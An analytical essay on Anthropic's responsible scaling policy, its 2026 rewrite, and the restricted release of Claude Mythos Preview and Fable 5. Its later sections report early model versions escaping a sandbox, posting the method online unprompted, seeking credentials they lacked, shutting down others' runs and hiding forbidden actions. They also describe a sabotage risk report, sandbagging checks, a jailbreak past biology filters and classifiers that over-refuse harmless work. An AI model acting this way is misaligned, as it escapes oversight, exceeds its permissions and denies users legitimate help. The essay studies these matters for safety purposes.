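It also assumes good elicitation. Suppose the evaluators draw out so little ability that a model at 198 units looks like one at 99. It passes the first test, and a fourfold increase then takes it to 792 units, well past the threshold. The margin allows for an error of up to 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times. If the tests understate a model's effective compute by more than that, it can cross the threshold between two tests without warning.

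The more basic problem was where to place the warning line. To set it six times below the danger threshold, evaluators had to know where that threshold was, and nobody had built a model that dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The policy it issued that month kept the fourfold interval as a trigger for full testing, but replaced the sixfold margin with the affirmative case that it later could not make for Claude Opus 4. The new rule no longer required a precise distance to the threshold, but someone still had to decide how far below it a model needed to be.

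### When caution is worth its cost

A simple rule underlies this kind of precaution, though Anthropic's policy does not state it. A developer should restrict a model when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the harm to expect from an unrestricted release if it has, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. A small probability can justify action if the harm is large enough.

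The following figures are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has crossed a biological threshold. If it has, an unrestricted release brings a 1-in-200 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, so *H* is $5 billion. The expected harm is 0.10 × $5 billion, or $500 million. Classifiers that cost $50 million are worth having, as they would be at any probability above 1 percent. A three-month delay that costs $1 billion is not worth it unless the probability exceeds 20 percent. If the classifiers already prevent nine-tenths of the harm, a delay is even harder to justify, because it can prevent at most the remaining $50 million of expected harm.

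This may explain why both companies added safeguards in 2025 and neither reported postponing a launch. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 200, the expected harm falls to $5 million, and even the classifiers cost more than they save. None of the tests of Claude Opus 4 was precise enough to distinguish between these two cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not sure how gains measured in a trial translate to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The experts it consulted also disagreed about how much a lack of hands-on laboratory skill would hinder an attacker.

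IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison of company policy with British government guidance, tentatively proposed defining thresholds as yearly probabilities. If a company set its ASL-4 threshold at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, its ASL-3 threshold would be a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. Such numbers would make the company's risk tolerance public and easier to criticise, but the risk itself would be no easier to measure. A company could report a figure above or below the threshold, and no one could prove it wrong.

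Incentives are also a problem, because the developer bears most of *C*, in lost sales and engineering time, while people outside the company would suffer most of *H*. A company that weighed only its own losses would restrict too little, even with perfect estimates.

### The strain in 2026

The biological threshold at least had tests that a model could plausibly fail. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became harder to assess as its models improved. A model reached this threshold if it could fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Such a researcher plans, investigates and works with colleagues for weeks, but most of the available tests covered tasks of a few hours.

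In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored well below Anthropic's cutoffs on most of these tests. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and none thought it could. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 argues that the model would not stay coherent over several weeks and would lack the judgement needed to work with others. It also says that, with very effective supporting software, models might not be far from the threshold.

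Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* dates the next release to 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model concludes that the model was also below the threshold, but bases this mainly on qualitative impressions and another staff survey. METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reports that 16 people were surveyed. They knew the work better than any outsider could, but the model being assessed was their employer's product. Anthropic acknowledged on 10 February that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

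Under the policy, a model past this threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model's own goals did not create an unacceptable risk. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every clearly more capable frontier model, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold. It thus accepted the main requirement for models past the threshold while maintaining that none had crossed it.

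Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* came out five days after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale. It considers whether the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model used in AI research could plant flaws in code or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

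The report makes four main claims: Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals; tests found no sign of such goals; the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them; and it is not good enough at concealed reasoning or long-term planning to do serious harm under Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic bases the first claim partly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which many people had used without reporting warning signs, and concedes that this argument will not hold for every future model. Anthropic wrote the report to avoid relying on difficult judgements of ability, but the last two claims, about half of the argument, still depend on them.

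Anthropic had a similar doubt about its next biological threshold, which concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme. In November 2025 the company said that ruling this out for Claude Opus 4.5 was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than its predecessors, though the resulting protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold.

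Treating Claude Opus 4.5 as past that threshold would have required ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified. Its 2023 policy had promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model, but the company withdrew that promise in March 2025, calling it needlessly complex. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had the stronger safeguards ready and acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. Six months later, without the next level of safeguards ready, it treated Opus 4.5 as below the threshold despite similar doubt. The evidence may have justified both decisions, but the cautious choice would have been much harder to carry out for Opus 4.5.

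Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably give the right answer for the next major model. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the "act as though" rule.

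## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite: from a duty to pause to conditional promises

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in time. It could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or, if it could not protect the weights, delete them. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable as the one it could not yet secure.

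Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4, so it did not need these rules in 2025. The next level of safeguards would have been much harder to reach. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the general duty to pause with promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what rivals are doing. That version has governed every Claude release since, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview.

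The old duty to pause always had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace the exception to 2023 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies published by the research centre GovAI. The exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy.

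Few people seem to have read the policy that way. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### What version 3.0 put in place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ little for known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the industry-wide recommendation.

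The gap is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go further and make its models hard for even well-resourced teams to misuse or steal. That would probably require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Under its old policy, Anthropic expected to need a comparable standard itself.

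For automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic now publishes its detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. By 2 April, it had met two of them by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than getting results from it, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

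The other new document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and the riskiest internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at launch, a Risk Report has to assess the company's models together. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models.

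### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development or release should go ahead. Afterwards, they send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that releasing a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar dangers. If Anthropic relies on this argument and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the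 public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic does not explain why this argument needs extra approval, but there is good reason to distrust it. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would change almost nothing, so each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is negligible, even though together they create the danger. Executives under pressure to launch will find the argument attractive, and they can use it whenever a rival catches up. The extra approval involves people who are not running the launch, but it is only a procedural hurdle. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, also has a large say in whether the argument played a "major role".

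External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge the report's conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request reviews in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to the unredacted reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

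Anthropic sought an outside review before one was compulsory. Its first Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, which had also seen unpublished material, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The conclusion could still be right, but the review shows that an outside reader can find a real weakness in these reports. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to change course after such a finding.

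### When Appendix A requires a delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which covers three situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence required | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
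| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own overall reduction of risk matches or exceeds theirs, as far as it can tell |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

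A model that was dangerous only because it could help build biological weapons would therefore not trigger a delay under this appendix. A model past the research threshold would not trigger one either if one careless competitor were three months behind, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures.

Missing information has the same effect, because each promise depends on clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models or their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough evidence. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks both its benefits and its drawbacks are "pretty low".

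Anthropic made explicit in April that it remains free to pause even when the appendix does not require it to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

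Anthropic had once hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic reports in its announcement of version 3.0 that it remained uncertain about biological risk. It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the uncertainty, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused on this evidence, observers would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

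The later safeguards may also have been impossible to achieve in time. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, thresholds at which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

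Karnofsky adds that the prospect of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. He argues that staff can describe the risk more honestly if a finding no longer forces a pause.

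He explicitly considers commercial cost and wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because expensive measures with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work in general. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals work best, and his main example is the effort to make Claude resist jailbreaks on biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the old policy required strong protection. However, a commenter on his post said that a team had found a general way past the biological filters in roughly 40 person-hours, and that the flaw was fixed after the team reported it.

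This example also supports the old policy. Anthropic built the classifiers under a rule that called for restricting its models if it failed. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that leadership supported, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still be strong incentives. He accepts that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well.

### The critics' case

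Some critics regard the rewrite as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and said the employees had encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter quoted, replied that he had been describing what the text clearly required at the time, not whether Anthropic might later change it. Hubinger's distinction is accurate, but someone relying on a promise to pause mainly wants to know whether the company will pause, and clear wording is little help if the company can rewrite the promise before it becomes hard to keep.

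A more practical objection is that a promise that depends on what rivals do fails when it is most needed. Restraint by the other companies may matter much more when one competitor is reckless than when all are careful, but that is also when Anthropic's duty to delay lapses, unless Anthropic has a clear lead. Defenders reply that restraint by one company achieves least in this situation.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while justifying deployment will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. They think that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should do more to push for regulation that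 binds everyone.

They nevertheless became more positive about the rewrite over time. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. They also value the reports on internal models. Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while rivals continued, so the argument against pausing unilaterally does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

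### Testing the argument with two developers

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Developers A and B each have a model they cannot show to be safe, and each can either proceed or pause until it has better safeguards. Each score is how good a company considers the outcome for itself, and the percentage is the chance of a catastrophe.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
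| **A pauses** | A scores 3, B scores 3; risk 1% | A scores 0, B scores 4; risk 6% |
| **A proceeds** | A scores 4, B scores 0; risk 6% | A scores 1, B scores 1; risk 10% |

Without promises, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by proceeding, whatever the other does, so both proceed and the risk is 10 percent, although both would prefer a joint pause.

If A promises to pause whatever B does, B scores 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing, so it proceeds, and the risk is 6 percent. If A instead promises to pause only if B does, B must choose between a joint pause, worth 3, and a race, worth 1. It pauses, and the risk falls to 1 percent. A conditional promise therefore works better than an unconditional one against a rival with these preferences.

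This result holds only if A can see what B is doing. Let *q* be the probability that A recognises a genuine pause by B. If A fails to recognise it, A proceeds and B scores 0. B's expected score is therefore 3*q* from pausing and 1 from proceeding, so B pauses only if *q* is greater than one-third. Anthropic admits that it will often lack information about its rivals, so its conditional promises have a serious weakness.

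Now suppose B is behind and wants to catch up, so a joint pause is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 3. B will proceed whatever A promises. The conditional promise then leads to a race and a 10 percent risk, while an unconditional pause by A would keep the risk at 6 percent. Karnofsky thinks today's industry resembles this version more than the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals will rarely have any effect.

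Anthropic would dispute the 6 percent. It claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the cautious company would lose influence and the ability to do useful research. If the risk with B alone at the frontier were 12 percent, A would be right to proceed. The disagreement depends on whether a cautious developer at the frontier removes more risk through its research and influence than it adds by building another dangerous model and intensifying the race. Nobody has measured this, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer being yes.

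A might also not keep an unconditional promise. Once B proceeds, A scores 0 by pausing and 1 by breaking its word, so it will pause only if breaking its word would lose it more than 1 in reputation. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise offered much less protection than the table suggests. But proceeding would still have done some harm to Anthropic's reputation, and it would do less under version 3.0.

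### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some of its measures to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

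The clauses have different effects when a company does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival lacks them. Anthropic's old policy also started from strong safeguards that it could relax. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic starts from a lower level and adopts stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It can therefore proceed without those measures when it is unsure what its rivals are doing. Google DeepMind's wording was looser than either company's, since it did not specify how many other companies had to act or what evidence would count.

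OpenAI's clause is stricter as written but could still permit a large reduction in safeguards. If the other developer has almost none, OpenAI can drop most of its own and still be more protective. The main limit is then OpenAI's judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, which is itself a marginal-risk argument.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's promises to delay, and its duty to seek an external review of a heavily redacted report, depend on whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has defined this threshold in four ways since May 2025.

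| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or progress doubles compared with the rate expected without significant help from AI, and the trend "could" lead to further acceleration |
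| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement test; or progress doubles compared with both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and the trend "seems likely" to lead to further acceleration |

In both of the later versions, the doubling counts only if automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power for training triples and better algorithms make it three times as effective, giving 9-fold progress. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress, so doubling the rate means 81-fold progress in one year, not 18-fold.

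This is a demanding standard. If computing power still grows only threefold that year, algorithms must improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The July revision matters most if progress would have slowed without AI. For example, progress might have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but stayed at 9-fold with it. Two years at the slower rate would give 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress, so AI would have doubled the expected rate, and the model could have met the April definition. In July Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest earlier rate. If that was 9-fold a year, progress must now reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic decided not to count such cases because AI might go on offsetting the slowdown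 without accelerating progress.

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. Readers had been unsure whether doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the growth in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said on its updates page that the new wording did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. One of these, the replacement test, gave a model another way to cross the threshold, so the revision does not look like a simple effort to make the threshold harder to cross.

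The July revision raised the bar compared with April by adding the historical comparison and changing "could" to "seems likely". It is less clear whether it raised the bar compared with February, because Anthropic's February definition also measured progress against a historical period. A model that merely kept progress at its usual pace would probably not have met that definition either.

The charge of moving thresholds as models approach them is strongest for the February rewrite. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to show that its models were below it, and kept only the more distant one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also stopped committing to the affirmative case on misaligned goals that the lower threshold required. Its Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis, so the practical loss may be smaller than the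 new text suggests.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons to require more ability from the model but less damage from the weapon. Until May 2026, it asked whether a model could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now asks whether a model could replace one of the few hundred or so experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

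Version 3.4, from 8 July, is the latest known version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the threshold definitions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two executives approve the reports in which Anthropic states whether its models have crossed the thresholds. They can therefore propose changes to thresholds they will later have to apply, and the process is the same whether a change is a sincere correction or just convenient.

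## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: two months between restricted and general release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, largely because the model was skilled at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Nine weeks later it released a somewhat stronger successor to the public as Claude Fable 5. Approved users got the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.

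| Date (2026) | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 February | 24-hour alignment review | A small testing group at Anthropic |
| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff, and later some outside pilot users |
| 7 April | Restricted access through Project Glasswing | About 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expands | About 150 more organisations, once they meet security requirements |
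| 9 June | General release of Fable 5; restricted access to Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable 5); existing users of Mythos Preview (Mythos 5) |

### A 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company worried it might damage internal systems. Anthropic therefore limited the first version to a small group for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. According to Anthropic's system card, they replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

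The reviewers missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, gaining broad internet access on the way. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Other early versions searched for login credentials they had not been given, published a colleague's internal material, and shut down other researchers' test runs. In very rare cases, early versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide them.

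Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. A one-day review is poorly suited to catching rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one long session out of 10,000 (an invented figure). Reviewers who examine 1,000 sessions have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, but a company that then runs 100,000 sessions should expect it ten times. Anthropic also found that its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, and that having only a few people in the review reduced the variety of tasks.

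Anthropic judged the risk manageable in hindsight but wrote that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent". It plans to repeat the review for future models, with more tests inside the tools its staff use. It later rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The evidence on cyberattacks

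Attacking a program requires a flaw in it and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Earlier models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the restriction.

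The clearest comparison used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

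Mythos Preview also found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in every major operating system and web browser. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer receives data over a network, it reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could choose a starting number so distant that a calculation overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the number as both below a gap and above the highest byte already received. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and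 crash. Mythos Preview found the flaw in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, obtained similar results. It uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

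AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but could not finish a second simulation focused on industrial control systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model tested by May completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

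These networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected organisations once it had a foothold in their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A restriction that no policy required

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was not triggered by a written threshold. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3 of that policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

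In the areas the policy does cover, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk as low. It thought its classifiers were sufficient protection against known biological and chemical weapons, and that the risk from novel ones would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold.

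Anthropic could call the catastrophic risk low and still consider the model too dangerous to sell because its policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks that shut down hospitals for a week would be a disaster but might not meet that definition. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a lower threshold, which covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people, as well as damage of $1 billion.

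Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019, and could lift the restriction the same way. Its stated condition for doing so was to develop safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, but its public updates in May and June did not specify a test the safeguards had to pass, how many flaws defenders had to fix first, or a date. If Anthropic's policy had included a cyber threshold, as OpenAI's does, the same test results could have triggered a written requirement, and outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic met it.

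### One model with three sets of safeguards

During Project Glasswing, Anthropic guarded against misuse of Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. Partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block anything, because a defender often has to build an exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. A criminal could make the same request, so a general release needed different safeguards.

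Anthropic's solution was to offer one new model in "two configurations", Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a third planned for biologists.

| Version | Users | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Rerouted to a weaker model | Mostly rerouted to a weaker model |
| Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Safeguards lifted | Safeguards kept |
| Biology programme | A small number of vetted researchers | Safeguards kept | Safeguards lifted |

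Separate programmes limit the damage if an approved user is malicious or careless. For example, someone who steals a security company's account gets help with exploits but not with biological viruses.

The classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or is part of an attempt at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If a classifier flags the request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user is notified. Users whose harmless requests are flagged therefore still get a competent answer, while attackers get only the help of a model that was already on sale. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no rerouting.

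Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones.

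Outside testing supported the claim that these safeguards were strong. People competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another tester tried individual harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

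To help detect misuse, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker may split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, and investigators can connect them only if they can still read the earlier ones. Anthropic promised not to use the data for training.

### The cost to legitimate users

The day after launch, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, by The Register reporter Claburn (2026), described complaints from customers whose harmless questions the model had refused.

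The 95 percent figure is an average, so it reveals little about the people most affected. If 100 people each held one session, and four of them were biologists whose every question was rerouted, Anthropic could truthfully report that 96 percent of sessions involved no rerouting, even though the model would be useless for the biologists' work.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that the work had produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. Most outside biologists could not use the new model this way. In August Anthropic relaxed the safeguards for clinical work, but conceded that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development because it rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design.

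Fable 5 also limited help with developing frontier language models, and Anthropic did not tell users at first. Open-source researchers objected, as did safety experts who usually side with the company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic apologised, admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the limits visible. Hidden limits are worse for users than open refusals, because someone who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or restricted, and may draw false conclusions from it.

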